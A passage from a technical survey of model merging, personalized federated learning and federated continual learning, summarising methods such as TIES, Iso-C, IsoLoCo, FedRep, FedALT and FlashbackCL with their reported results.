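- Match weights. Pair the units whose incoming and outgoing weights are most alike. The best pairing in one layer depends on the layers next to it, so the algorithm goes through the layers in random order, improving one at a time, until nothing changes. It needs no data and takes seconds to minutes.
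- Learn the order in a training loop that lowers the loss of the merged model. This gave the best results and cost by far the most.

All three methods removed the barrier on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for very wide networks but not for networks of ordinary width, and on ImageNet the barrier shrank by 67%. A method can fail even if a good ordering of the units exists, because there are far too many orderings to check.

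One experiment close to the federated case trained two networks on different parts of a 100-class image dataset. One part had 20% of the examples of classes 0–49 and 80% of those of classes 50–99, and the other had the reverse. After alignment, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy. It did worse than a network trained on all the data, and worse than averaging the two original networks' outputs.

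When there are more than two models, the method aligns each one to the mean of the others, and that mean may itself be a bad model, as the average of A and B was. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) proposes merging the models in pairs instead, then merging the results in pairs, which takes more computation.

### From plain averaging to task vectors

When replicas start from the same weights, the simplest way to merge them is to average their weights. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) did this with the models from a search for good training settings, where all but the best are usually discarded. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, 72 times on ImageNet with different settings. The best single model had an accuracy of 80.4%, while the average of all 72 had 80.0% because some of the models were poor. So they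 built the average step by step, starting with the best model and adding each other model only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall. This "greedy soup" reached 81.0%. On five test sets with unusual pictures, such as sketches, it scored 50.8%, against 47.8% for the best single model.

Averaging helped more when the models' changes from the starting point were closer to perpendicular. Distance between replicas helped here, but all 72 had learned the same task.

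When each replica has learned a different task, averaging dilutes what each has learned. Let $w_0$ be the shared starting point and $w_i$ the model fine-tuned on task $i$. The difference $u_i=w_i-w_0$ is that model's task vector. If eight task vectors are at right angles, the average moves only an eighth of the way along each. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, therefore add the vectors and choose the length of the step separately:

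$$w_{\text{merged}}=w_0+\beta\sum_i u_i$$

Setting $\beta=1/N$ gives plain averaging of $N$ models. The value is chosen on held-out validation data. For pairs of image tasks, the merged model kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of eight models kept 91.2%.

Subtracting a task vector also works. The team fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

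Adding vectors still lets them interfere. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found two causes. Most of the changes that fine-tuning makes are unimportant (keeping the largest 20% hardly affected accuracy), yet in an average they water down the important ones. And different models may push the same parameter in opposite directions. Their method handles each in turn:

1. Trim. In each task vector, set all but the largest 20% or so of the changes to zero.
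2. Elect a sign. For each parameter, add up the remaining changes across models and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge. Average only the changes that have this sign, ignoring zeros, then scale the result and add it to $w_0$.

Suppose four models change a parameter by 0.8, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.02. The plain average is 0.23. TIES drops the 0.02, picks the positive sign because the positive changes have the larger total, and averages 0.8 and 0.6 to get 0.7. The −0.5 lowers the plain average but has no effect on the size of the TIES result.

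On seven language tasks, plain averaging of T5-large models scored 59.6%, task arithmetic 73.3% and TIES 76.9%. The separate specialist models scored 88.8%, and one model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1%. In a smaller setting with 11 tasks, Yadav and colleagues gave TIES the correct sign for each parameter's change, taken from a model trained on all the tasks. Its accuracy rose from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to that model's 73.1%. Most of the remaining loss therefore came from moving parameters in the wrong direction, but finding the correct directions had required training on the pooled data.

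### Balancing the directions of the update

TIES treats every parameter separately, but a layer's weights form a matrix and work together. Singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength. *No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the summed task vectors of image models. A few directions dominated the sum because related tasks, such as reading digits and reading traffic signs, had changed the weights in similar ways. Tasks unlike the others, such as recognizing car models, were poorly represented in those directions, and the merged model performed poorly on them.

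The Iso-C method keeps all the directions and replaces each strength with the average strength, so strengths of 9, 2 and 1 all become 4. A variant, Iso-CTS, also swaps the weakest shared directions for ones that matter to a single task. The table gives the average accuracy across the tasks, in percent, for one mid-sized image model.

| Method | 8 models | 14 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
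| Pretrained model, no fine-tuning | 55.3 | 61.3 | 59.7 |
| Plain averaging | 72.2 | 69.5 | 65.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 75.4 | 70.5 | 65.8 |
| TIES | 79.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 |
| Iso-C | 90.6 | 84.8 | 79.6 |
| Iso-CTS | 91.1 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Separate specialists | 94.6 | 92.8 | 93.2 |

Every method gets worse as the number of models grows. With 20 models, plain averaging recovers only 5.6 of the 33.5 points that fine-tuning gained. Yadav and colleagues saw the same trend for language tasks, where sign conflicts became more common with each model added. The spectral methods lose less, but Marczak and colleagues tested them only on images.

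### Longer training apart

Time apart did no harm in Frankle and colleagues' experiments, where the copies shared their data, but it does when the replicas learn different tasks. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, on seven tasks for between 2 and 2,048 steps and merged the results. From 256 to 2,048 steps, the individual models improved from 78.2% to 81.9%, while merges by task arithmetic lost 3.7 points, merges by TIES lost 4.5, and spectral methods lost about 2.4 to 3.5. Plain averaging was the only method that didn't decline, but it never got above 65.2%. The effect was stronger for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small matrices added to a frozen model.

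Horoi and colleagues trace the loss to the late steps of training, when the specialists mostly memorize a small number of difficult examples. Merging mostly erases these, while the easy examples survive. They recommend stopping each specialist's training early, which requires planning the merge in advance. If replicas have already been apart for a long time, the knowledge most at risk is the unusual cases that only one of them has learned, and the average score may barely drop when those are lost.

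### A DiLoCo synchronization is a merge

In July 2026, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* showed that a DiLoCo synchronization is itself a merge of task vectors. If the outer optimizer has no momentum, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{\eta_{\text{out}}}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\bigl(w^i_{t+1}-w_t\bigr)$$

which is task arithmetic with $\beta=\eta_{\text{out}}/N$. The last shared model plays the part of the pretrained one, and each replica's change is a task vector (a pseudo-gradient with its sign reversed). DiLoCo is then a long series of small merges.

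The researchers replaced averaging with five merging methods, using eight replicas and 30 local steps. Averaging gave a loss of 2.990. TIES and DARE, a method that drops changes at random, did slightly worse, and their losses rose as they dropped more changes. Iso-C lowered the loss to 2.929. Iso-CTS lowered it only to 2.986, presumably because replicas trained to predict text from one dataset have no special tasks to protect.

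IsoLoCo adds DiLoCo's outer momentum to Iso-C. These are the final losses for a 178-million-parameter model, which reached 2.881 with data-parallel training.

| Replicas | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no momentum | 2.887 | 2.937 | 3.064 | 3.357 | 3.601 |
| DiLoCo | 2.869 | 2.911 | 3.005 | 3.195 | 3.355 |
| Iso-C, no momentum | 2.855 | 2.891 | 2.992 | 3.162 | 3.280 |
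| IsoLoCo | 2.842 | 2.864 | 2.930 | 3.062 | 3.160 |

IsoLoCo's lead over DiLoCo grows from 0.9% with one replica to 5.8% with 128. A single replica has nothing to merge with, so a small part of the gain must come from a better optimizer. Most of the benefit came from weakening the strongest directions. With eight replicas, doing only that gave a loss of 2.894, close to the full method's 2.889, while only strengthening the weak directions gave 2.931.

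IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo shrinks when replicas train apart for longer. With eight replicas, it fell from 2.1% at 30 local steps to 0.6% at 240. The largest model tested had a billion parameters, and no replica's data contradicted another's.

### Limits for language models

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged eight language models at a time, each fine-tuned from the same base on a different classification task. They used five methods, including plain averaging, task arithmetic and TIES, on base models of up to 14 billion parameters. Every combination lost accuracy, typically 10–25% of the fine-tuned models' score.

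The loss of accuracy varied widely between tasks, which the average does not show. For the 14-billion-parameter model, plain averaging lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 95.1% on judging the sentiment of film reviews, from 88.7% to 62.4% on recognizing whether two questions mean the same, and from 84.5% to 12.7% on identifying what a pronoun refers to. The pronoun test has only two possible answers, so the merged model was mostly giving the opposite of the right one, possibly because it had picked up another task's convention about which label means yes. With the 7-billion-parameter model, all five methods scored exactly 63.2% on the question pairs, which suggests that the merged models gave the same answer for every pair.

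Cao and colleagues conclude that the mix of tasks determines whether a merge fails and that the merging method hardly matters. Their evidence supports the first claim well, but the second is too strong, since DARE lost about three times as much as the other methods on some models, and they did not test the spectral methods that did best on images.

Their more useful finding came from merging all 28 pairs of the eight specialists and checking which measurements correlated with the loss. The distance between the two models' last-layer activations on the same inputs correlated significantly for four of the five methods. Four measures of conflict between the task vectors, including how often their signs differ and the angle between them, had no significant correlation with the loss. There is a geometric reason for this. If two models' activations lie a distance $\Delta$ apart, any merged model's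 activations must be at least $\Delta/2$ from those of one of them. This limits how well a merge can copy the models' internal states, not their answers, but it explains why a conflict can show up in activations and not in weights.

The measurement needs only five examples per task. In one group of eight LoRA models, the worst-hit task lost 70.8% of its score. Replacing one of the eight with a more compatible model reduced the worst loss to 17.8%. Of 25 randomly chosen groups, only one kept every task within 10% of its original score.

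Public language models still often merge well. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that merged models frequently beat both the base model and the best fine-tuned one on tests of general ability. The methods that moved the weights furthest from the base performed worst. These results are compatible with those of Cao and colleagues, who tested whether the merged model could still do each specialist's task, because a merge that stays near the base can improve general ability and still lose most of one specialist's ability at its task.

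Larger models seem to merge better. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) merged nine specialists and got an average loss of 0.739 at half a billion parameters and 0.430 at 32 billion. Larger models have a lower loss even before merging, which explains part of the drop, but they also needed fewer specialists to come close to the best loss that merging could reach. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), there is no rigorous explanation of why large models merge as well as they do, and no agreed benchmark for merging.

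### Distilling the replicas or keeping them apart

Averaging outputs avoids the problem of arrangement. Networks A and B both output $x$, so the average of their outputs is also $x$. An ensemble does this directly by running every replica on every input, but this multiplies the computation for each answer by the number of replicas.

Distillation requires extra computation only once, during training. It runs the replicas on a set of inputs, which need no labels, and averages the probabilities they assign to each possible answer. It then trains a single new model, the student, to reproduce those averages, for example by minimizing the KL divergence from them. The replicas can have different starting points, and even different numbers of layers, because the method uses only their outputs.

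How much a student trained to copy the ensemble can gain over averaging weights depends on how the replicas diverged. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on ImageNet from the same starting point. Their ensemble reached 81.2% accuracy and their greedy soup, which averages weights, reached 81.0%, so a student would have gained almost nothing. There was more room for improvement with Ainsworth and colleagues' networks, which had different starting points and were trained on different data.

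Distillation trains the student to match the replicas only on the inputs in the set, so if a rare kind of request is missing, whatever the replicas had learned about it may be lost. It also doesn't resolve contradictions between replicas. If one replica gives "yes" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the student learns to say yes half the time.

The remaining option is to keep the replicas separate and send each request to the one best suited to it. This loses no knowledge to interference, and each answer takes about as much compute as one from a single model. But it requires storing every replica and building a router that can choose the right one, and the replicas learn nothing from each other.

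A mixture-of-experts model holds several versions of some layers and routes each piece of text to a few of them. *Upcycling Instruction Tuning from Dense to Mixture-of-Experts via Parameter Merging* (2024) turned an ordinary language model into one with eight experts, two of them active at a time. After training on 100,000 examples, it averaged 34.6% over nine benchmarks, against 29.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is weak evidence for merging replicas that have been apart for a long time, because the experts all came from one model and the result was larger than the original.

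## Deciding which parts stay common and which stay local

Clients can share some parameters and keep others local, instead of merging their replicas completely or keeping them separate. This helps when the correct output for the same input differs between clients, because then even perfect averaging produces a model that performs poorly for them.

### When no single model fits

Suppose two people rate photographs from 1 to 5, and a model has to predict the rating from the picture alone. The first person gives every colorful photograph a 5 and every gray one a 1, and the second does the reverse. Under squared error, the best common prediction is 3 for every photograph, so the common model doesn't distinguish colorful from gray, even though that difference determines both people's ratings. Correcting client drift can't help, because training on the pooled ratings gives the same 3.

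A small local part solves the problem. Let the clients share a function $\phi(x)$ that is 2 for colorful photographs and −2 for gray ones, and let each client $i$ keep one number $h_i$ of its own:

$$\text{rating}_i(x) = 3 + h_i\,\phi(x)$$

With $h_1=1$ and $h_2=-1$, every prediction is exact. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this result for linear models in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*. The best single model uses the average of the clients' local parts, which is 0 here, and its error grows as those parts differ more.

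When clients hold unequal amounts of data, a common model favors the client with more. If one client always wants an assistant to ask before sending an email, another never wants it to, and the first holds three quarters of the examples, the best common model gives "ask" a probability of 75%. If the model always picks the more likely option, it will ask every time, even for the second client.

If both people liked colorful photographs, $3+\phi(x)$ would suit both, even if one took only colorful pictures and the other only gray ones. *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction. One model can do well when only the inputs differ, but several specialized models often reach a lower loss when the relation between input and answer differs.

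Differences in how common each label is fall between those that favor shared parts and those that favor local ones. A school may look the same everywhere, but the best guess for an ambiguous image depends on which buildings are common nearby. In a set of satellite images that Jothimurugesan and colleagues used, the mix of building types in Africa changed sharply in 2014. A model trained on the worldwide data was then right 48% of the time on African images and 66% elsewhere.

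Whether two people's data conflict also depends on what the model receives as input. Arivazhagan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) point out in *Federated Learning with Personalization Layers* that data for such tasks often contains no description of the user. If each example included one, the two people's inputs would differ, and one model could learn both tastes. For a language model, a line in the prompt about the user's preferences may make local parameters unnecessary.

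### Local layers

In FedPer, a method by Arivazhagan and colleagues, each client keeps its own last layers of the network, and the server sends out the rest, called the body. Each client trains both parts together and returns only the body for averaging. The researchers tested FedPer on 30 people who had rated Flickr photographs from 1 to 5. With one of the two networks they tried, Federated Averaging did about as badly as random guessing, while FedPer learned individual tastes. Accuracy fell when they replaced the body with a single linear layer, so the shared part was also contributing.

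In FedRep, each client first trains its own small final layer (the head) for many steps with the shared body fixed, then trains the body for a few steps with the head fixed. Most local steps therefore leave the shared body unchanged. Collins and colleagues, who introduced the method, proved that for linear models with $d$ inputs and $N$ clients, each client needs about $d/N+\log N$ examples, up to constants, while a client training alone needs about $d$. With 1,000 inputs and 100 clients, that is roughly 15 examples instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

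The last layer isn't always the right one to keep local. *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* (Pillutla, Malik and colleagues, 2022) compared different choices of which part to keep local, using data naturally divided among about 800 to 1,100 users per task. The table gives average test accuracy in percent. "Adapters" are small extra modules inserted throughout the network.

| Task | Common model | Local first layer | Local last layer | Local adapters | Fully personal model |
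|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 23.8 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| Landmarks in photographs | 51.4 | 53.9 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 62.9 |
| Handwritten characters | 93.2 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

For speech recognition, a local first layer worked best, with a word error rate of 15.1% against 15.5% for a local last layer. Pillutla and colleagues attribute this to speakers reading literary English differing in accent and voice, which affects the input, whereas people continue the same sentence in different ways, which affects the output. On landmarks, fully personal models did worse than adapters because almost a quarter of the test pictures showed classes missing from the user's training data, and retraining the whole model made it forget them.

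*FedBN* (2021) keeps only the batch-normalization layers local. These layers subtract each unit's mean over many examples from its values, then divide by their spread. Suppose a unit's values are around 10 for one hospital's scanner and around 30 for another's. A shared layer subtracts 20, which leaves values around −10 for one hospital and 10 for the other, a difference with no medical meaning. If each hospital subtracts its own mean, the difference disappears. *FedBN* suits clients whose inputs look different but should be labeled the same way. It doesn't carry over directly to language models, which usually normalize each example separately. In image transformers, *FedPerfix* (2023) identifies the self-attention and classification layers as the most sensitive to personalization.

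### A personal model tied to the common one

In Ditto, each client has a complete model of its own, $w_i$, alongside the common model $w$. The server trains $w$ as usual, and the client minimizes

$$F_i(w_i)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w_i-w\|^2$$

The penalty is the same as in FedProx, but it applies to a model that the server never averages. For the two clients with equal curvature and minima at 0 and 10, the common model is 5, and each client has a loss of 12.5 there. With $\gamma=1$, the personal models are 2.5 and 7.5, and each client's loss falls to 3.1. A smaller $\gamma$ lets the personal models move further apart.

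Ditto doesn't require assuming which layers matter, but it doubles the memory each client needs. In Pillutla and colleagues' tests, it scored within a hundredth of a point of ordinary local fine-tuning of the common model on all three tasks in the table, so its penalty brought no improvement on average.

### One model per group

If clients fall into a few groups, each group can train its own model. In IFCA, the server sends all the group models to every client. Each client picks the one with the lowest loss on its own data, trains it and sends it back. The server then averages the models within each group, so clients with similar data still learn from one another. The number of groups has to be chosen in advance, and each client has to download every model.

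Groups also go out of date as clients' data changes. Li, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2024) followed 302 clients with satellite images over time. When many clients' data changed at once, moving clients between groups one by one left the groups more mixed than the whole population. Their method, *FIELDING*, therefore moves single clients by default, but regroups everyone if the center of any group shifts by more than a third of the average distance between centers. This raised final accuracy by 1.9 to 5.9 points over earlier grouping methods.

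Li and colleagues note that the mix of labels and the average input don't show whether the rule linking inputs to labels has changed. For example, two clients with the same photographs and opposite tastes could have identical label counts, so the server would need to compare their losses or gradients to tell them apart.

### Local adapters on a frozen language model

Most clients can't store two copies of a language model. Most recent work therefore freezes the pretrained weights $W_0$ and trains LoRA adapters, pairs of small matrices $A$ and $B$ that change a layer's output from $W_0x$ to $W_0x+BAx$. The server can average the adapters, leave them with the clients, or average some parts and leave the rest with the clients.

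Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately is not the same as averaging their products. As with whole networks, two adapters that do the same thing can cancel when averaged (for example, $A=B=1$ and $A=B=-1$). Starting all clients from the same adapter in every round makes this less likely. Some methods give every client the same frozen $A$, so that averaging $B$ gives the exact average of the products, but this leaves fewer parameters to train.

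*FedALT* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much performance each client loses by using a common adapter. Eight clients fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, each on a different language task. In FedALT, a client keeps training its own adapter from round to round and receives the average of the other clients' adapters, which stays frozen during local training. A small mixer learns how much weight to give each of the two for each input. The table gives test scores, where higher is better.

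| Client's task | Own adapter only | One averaged adapter | FedALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 73.8 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Finding what a pronoun refers to | 74.6 | 77.1 | 83.0 |
| Natural language inference | 58.7 | 59.5 | 67.7 |
| Detecting paraphrases | 71.0 | 72.3 | 77.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 55.8 | 53.4 | 59.4 |
| Sentiment | 46.6 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| Turning data into text | 55.1 | 49.2 | 53.1 |
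| Text classification | 67.2 | 66.4 | 71.6 |
| Average | 62.8 | 62.2 | 67.6 |

On average, the common adapter was only 0.6 points worse than training alone, but it helped four clients and hurt the other four, one of them by almost 6 points. FedALT beat training alone for every client except the one that turns data into text. The interference came from fitting eight tasks into one small adapter. The clients probably didn't contradict one another, since prompts in this collection of tasks generally state what to do.

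Grouping clients works for adapters too. In *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter model on four language-understanding tasks, with four clients per task. One common adapter averaged 82.0% accuracy, and 16 separate ones averaged 80.7%. Four group adapters reached 85.9% when every client combined two of them for each input, and 87.8% when the number could vary with the input. The server formed the groups by comparing the clients' $B$ matrices after brief local training. These were similar among clients with the same task, but the $A$ matrices showed no such pattern. Grouping helped some tasks much more than others. On one paraphrase test, accuracy rose from 76.4% with an averaged adapter to 86.9%, but on film-review sentiment it was 93.3% either way.

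Sometimes the groups are known beforehand. The survey *Foundational Models and Federated Learning* (2025) describes a multilingual model with separate adapters for each language family, which reduced bias between languages but required more communication. When the groups are not known, *CF-LoRA* (2026) groups clients with similar adaptations.

Other designs, such as *SDFLoRA* (2026), split each client's adapter into a shared and a private module. In *FedLAFP*, Yi, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue that the two modules should have different forms. In their simulation, ordinary LoRA adapters were easier to average across clients, while a more flexible type better captured what was specific to one client. Combining the two beat the best alternative by an average of 1.3 points on four image tasks.

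Learning preferences is closer to learning values than any of these tasks is. Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, trained an 82-million-parameter language model to favor the answers that people preferred. Five clients held 120 pairs of answers each. The clients trained both the base model and their adapters, but shared only the base model. Gradients became smaller than with a fully shared model, but accuracy was similar, at about 80%, and Jiang and Sarkar measured it on the clients' training pairs. No pair belonged to two clients, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when clients judge the same answers differently.

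### A procedure for deciding

An engineer can find out what to keep local by sending models to the clients, without moving any data:

1. Score three models on each client's held-out data: the common model, a model trained on that client's data alone, and the common model after brief local fine-tuning. Read the results client by client, since the average can hide losses, as it did with the eight language tasks.
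2. Allow for noise. With 100 test examples and accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so a client that appears to lose 2 points may not be losing anything.
3. Find out what the losing clients disagree about by running each local model on other clients' data. If models that do well at home fail elsewhere on familiar kinds of input, the clients want different answers and need local parts or separate groups. If they fail only on unfamiliar inputs, better training of a common model may be enough. Average drift at the optimum can't settle this, because it is zero for two clients with equal curvature and contradictory answers.
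4. Find the layers. Starting from the common model, let clients fine-tune one part at a time with everything else frozen, and keep local the smallest part that recovers most of the gap. On next-word prediction, adapters with 1.2% of the model's parameters recovered 72% of the gain from full personalization, and the last layer, with 14%, recovered almost 90%.
5. Confirm the choice with a full federated run, and repeat the test when the clients' data changes.

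The last step matters because the quick test in step 4 can mislead. In Pillutla and colleagues' experiments, the test picked the best part for landmarks and handwriting. For next-word prediction, it ranked the first layer narrowly ahead, but that layer came last after joint training. Distance between replicas is no better a guide, because classifiers tend to drift most even when clients agree on every label, and in that case the drift is an error to correct.

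### The price of local parts

When some parts of a model stay local, the clients' replicas are meant to differ, so a difference between them no longer shows that something has gone wrong. Someone has to specify where the replicas must still agree, for instance on which requests to refuse, and test each client's complete model for that agreement. Testing only the common part isn't enough, even if it is frozen, because a local adapter can change the output of every layer it is attached to.

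Local parts also harm some clients. On next-word prediction, personalization raised training accuracy on every device but lowered test accuracy on some, mostly those with few examples. Stronger regularization narrowed the spread across devices but lowered the average. A client can limit the harm by testing the common and personalized models on held-out data and keeping the common one if it does better.

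The shared part also needs protection from local training. When Bian and colleagues let clients train the shared adapter along with their own, the average score fell from 67.6 to 65.8, even though clients were training more parameters.

The risk grows when new clients join. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Onboarding Without Forgetting*, started with 80 clients on CIFAR-10 and added five at each of four later steps, without retraining the earlier ones. When only the newcomers updated the shared model, they gained about 3 to 6 points over training alone, but the first 80 clients lost from 3 to more than 15 points, depending on the method. Freezing the shared model after the first step prevented these losses but cut the newcomers' gain to about 0.7 to 1.5 points. Their own method reserves part of the network for each group of new clients and blocks later changes to it, much as some continual-learning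 methods add parameters for each new task.

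## Learning new tasks over time without forgetting old ones

Hospitals replace scanners and phone users change their habits, so a client's data usually changes while its model is in use. Continual learning trains a model on a sequence of tasks. A network that trains only on the newest task usually gets worse at the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In federated continual learning, clients share a model, and each client learns a sequence of tasks, possibly in its own order, without being able to keep all its old data.

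The shared model can lose an ability in two ways. When a client starts a new task, its updates may overwrite parameters that an old task relied on. When clients train on different data, averaging their replicas may damage what each has learned. *FlashbackCL* (Ojewale, Chis and colleagues, 2026) calls the first temporal forgetting and the second spatial forgetting.

### Client drift as forgetting within a round

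The two-client example, with its minima at 0 and 10 and its joint minimum at 9, shows that these losses have the same cause. If both replicas start a round at 9 and take five local steps, client 1's replica moves to 5.3, and its loss on client 2's example rises from 4.5 to 99. It forgets most of what the shared model had learned from client 2 in one round. Client 2's replica ends near 10, and the average of the two replicas is 7.7, where the loss on client 2's example is 25.

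Averaging repairs part of the damage because client 2 still has its example. If client 2 had deleted it and trained on data like client 1's instead, both replicas would end the round at 5.3, and further rounds would move the shared model toward 0, where the loss on the old example is 450.

Legate, Caccia and Belilovsky (2023), in *Re-Weighted Softmax Cross-Entropy to Control Forgetting in Federated Learning*, measured this effect in a real network. They define how much client $i$'s replica forgets about client $k$'s data in round $t$ as

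$$\text{Acc}_k(w_t)-\text{Acc}_k(w_{t+1}^i)$$

which is the shared model's accuracy on client $k$'s held-out data minus that of client $i$'s replica after local training. They split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with a strong skew ($\alpha=0.1$), let ten take part in each round, and examined round 1,200. At the start of the round, the shared model was about 80% accurate on one client's data and 78% on that of the nine others. After local training, this client's replica scored 94% on its own data and 8% on the others', and it got nothing right for seven of them. The ten replicas lost between 30 and 70 points on average on the other clients' data.

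Much of the damage comes from classes that a client doesn't have. The standard loss compares the score $s_y$ of the correct class with the scores of all classes, so a client with no pictures of trucks can lower its loss by pushing the truck score down on every picture. Legate and colleagues weight each class by its share $\beta_c$ of the client's data:

$$-\Bigl[s_y-\log\sum_c \beta_c\, e^{s_c}\Bigr]$$

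A missing class has $\beta_c=0$, so the loss doesn't push its score down. In a run with this loss, the average changes for ten clients ranged from a gain of 2 points to a drop of 17. The shared model's final accuracy rose much less, from 83.6% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10, because averaging had already repaired most of the forgetting within each round. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it rose from 50.0% to 58.1%, and on handwritten characters it didn't improve.

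The new loss helped most when few clients took part in each round. Legate and colleagues suggest that training on participating clients helps the model retain what it learned from their data, while it gradually forgets the data of absent clients. Skew therefore makes forgetting over time worse, because fewer clients hold each kind of old data, and a new task at one of them may remove the last source of it. Forgetting also makes drift worse if clients try to preserve different old tasks, because their updates then pull the shared model in different directions.

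### Average accuracy and forgetting

Let $a_{t,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on $t$ tasks, out of $T$ in all. The two usual measures are

$$\text{average accuracy}=\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}a_{T,j},\qquad \text{forgetting}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Bigl(\max_{j\le t<T}a_{t,j}-a_{T,j}\Bigr)$$

Forgetting is the average drop from the best earlier accuracy on each old task to its final accuracy. Some papers instead report backward transfer, the average of $a_{T,j}-a_{j,j}$, which is negative when a model forgets.

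Suppose client 1 learns task A and then task B, while client 2 learns B and then A. Each task is a choice between two answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. These invented accuracies, in percent, show how the measures can differ between the shared model and the replicas.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1's replica after learning A | 90 | 50 |
| Client 2's replica after learning B | 50 | 90 |
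| Shared model after the first stage | 80 | 80 |
| Client 1's replica after learning B | 60 | 90 |
| Client 2's replica after learning A | 90 | 70 |
| Shared model after the second stage | 82 | 78 |

Client 1's replica finishes with an average accuracy of 75% and forgetting of 30 points, because its accuracy on A fell from 90% to 60%. Client 2's replica finishes with 80% and 20 points. The shared model also averages 80%, but its average forgetting is zero, since it gained 2 points on client 1's old task and lost 2 on client 2's. At every stage one client was training on A and the other on B, so the shared model kept receiving updates from both tasks. If both clients had learned A first, neither would have had data for A during the second stage. The shared model's forgetting is therefore a poor guide to the replicas' forgetting, which matters if people use the replicas between synchronizations.

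A low forgetting score can also mean that the model never learned much. *FedProTIP* (Cha, Chen and Vikalo, 2025) reports that Federated Averaging's forgetting fell from 63 points on IID data to 53 on skewed data, while its average accuracy fell from 18.9% to 15.8%.

Results also depend on whether the model receives a label identifying the task each test input belongs to. If a ten-class dataset is split into five tasks of two classes, a model with the task label chooses between two classes, and a model without it chooses among all ten.

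### Replaying old examples

The most direct remedy is for each client to store a few old examples and mix them into its training batches. Shah, Somireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Continual Learning as a Distributed Drift-Plus-Penalty Control Problem*, designed a method, FedQCL, that adjusts how much weight each old task gets. A client keeps a number $Q_k$, called a queue, for every old task $k$, and updates it in each round:

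$$Q_k\leftarrow\max\{Q_k+u_k-\delta,\;0\}$$

Here $u_k$ is how far the loss on the stored examples of task $k$ now lies above its level at the end of the previous task, and $\delta$ is the rise that the engineer will accept. The client then minimizes

$$V F_{\text{new}}(w)+\sum_k Q_k\,\hat F_k(w)$$

where $\hat F_k$ is the loss on the stored examples and $V$ sets the weight of the new task. With $\delta=0.1$, two rounds in which the loss is 0.3 too high raise $Q_k$ from 0 to 0.4. Once the loss returns to its old level, $Q_k$ falls by 0.1 per round. An old task thus gets more weight the longer its loss stays too high.

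Shah and colleagues compared FedQCL with methods from several families on CIFAR-100, divided into five tasks of 20 classes. Five clients trained for ten rounds per task and could each store 500 images. The model was given the task identity at test time.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Federated Averaging | 29.1 | 12 |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 37.5 | 24 |
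| Distillation from the previous model | 36.8 | 31 |
| Stored examples | 37.7 | 24 |
| Stored examples with the model's old outputs | 51.0 | 6 |
| Updates projected away from old tasks | 41.2 | 1 |
| FedQCL | 54.5 | 5 |

Plain replay was no better than a penalty. Storing the model's earlier outputs for each example and training the model to keep them made a much larger difference. The clients had similar class mixes ($\alpha=10$), so the experiment mainly tests forgetting over time rather than client drift.

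The choice of which examples to store also matters. Ojewale and colleagues first gave priority to classes that were rare across the federation, but new classes always got the highest priority and pushed out the old ones within a few rounds. In their final method, FlashbackCL, when the buffer is full, an incoming example from a smaller class replaces a random one from the largest class. An incoming example from the largest class can only replace another from that class.

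The test of FlashbackCL used CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, ten per round. The classes appeared in five phases of two, each lasting 40 rounds, and the model received no phase labels. Federated Averaging ended at 15.7% accuracy, about what a model that recognized only the last two classes could score. FlashbackCL reached 56.6%, and an older method, Flashback, reached 51.9%. But both also trained the server's model on 1,250 public images drawn at random from the whole dataset, which worked as a form of replay for every class. Without those images, Flashback fell to 15.9% and FlashbackCL to 39.0%.

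Ojewale and colleagues credit the balanced buffer for most of their gain over Flashback, but their evidence for balancing is weaker than they suggest. Without public images, a method with a randomly filled buffer reached 37.4%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is hardly different from FlashbackCL's 39.0%. The experiments support replay but don't clearly show that balancing the buffer helps. On CIFAR-100 without any change over time, plain Federated Averaging beat both methods (30.8% against 26.5% and 23.0%), so protection against forgetting lowered accuracy when there was nothing to forget.

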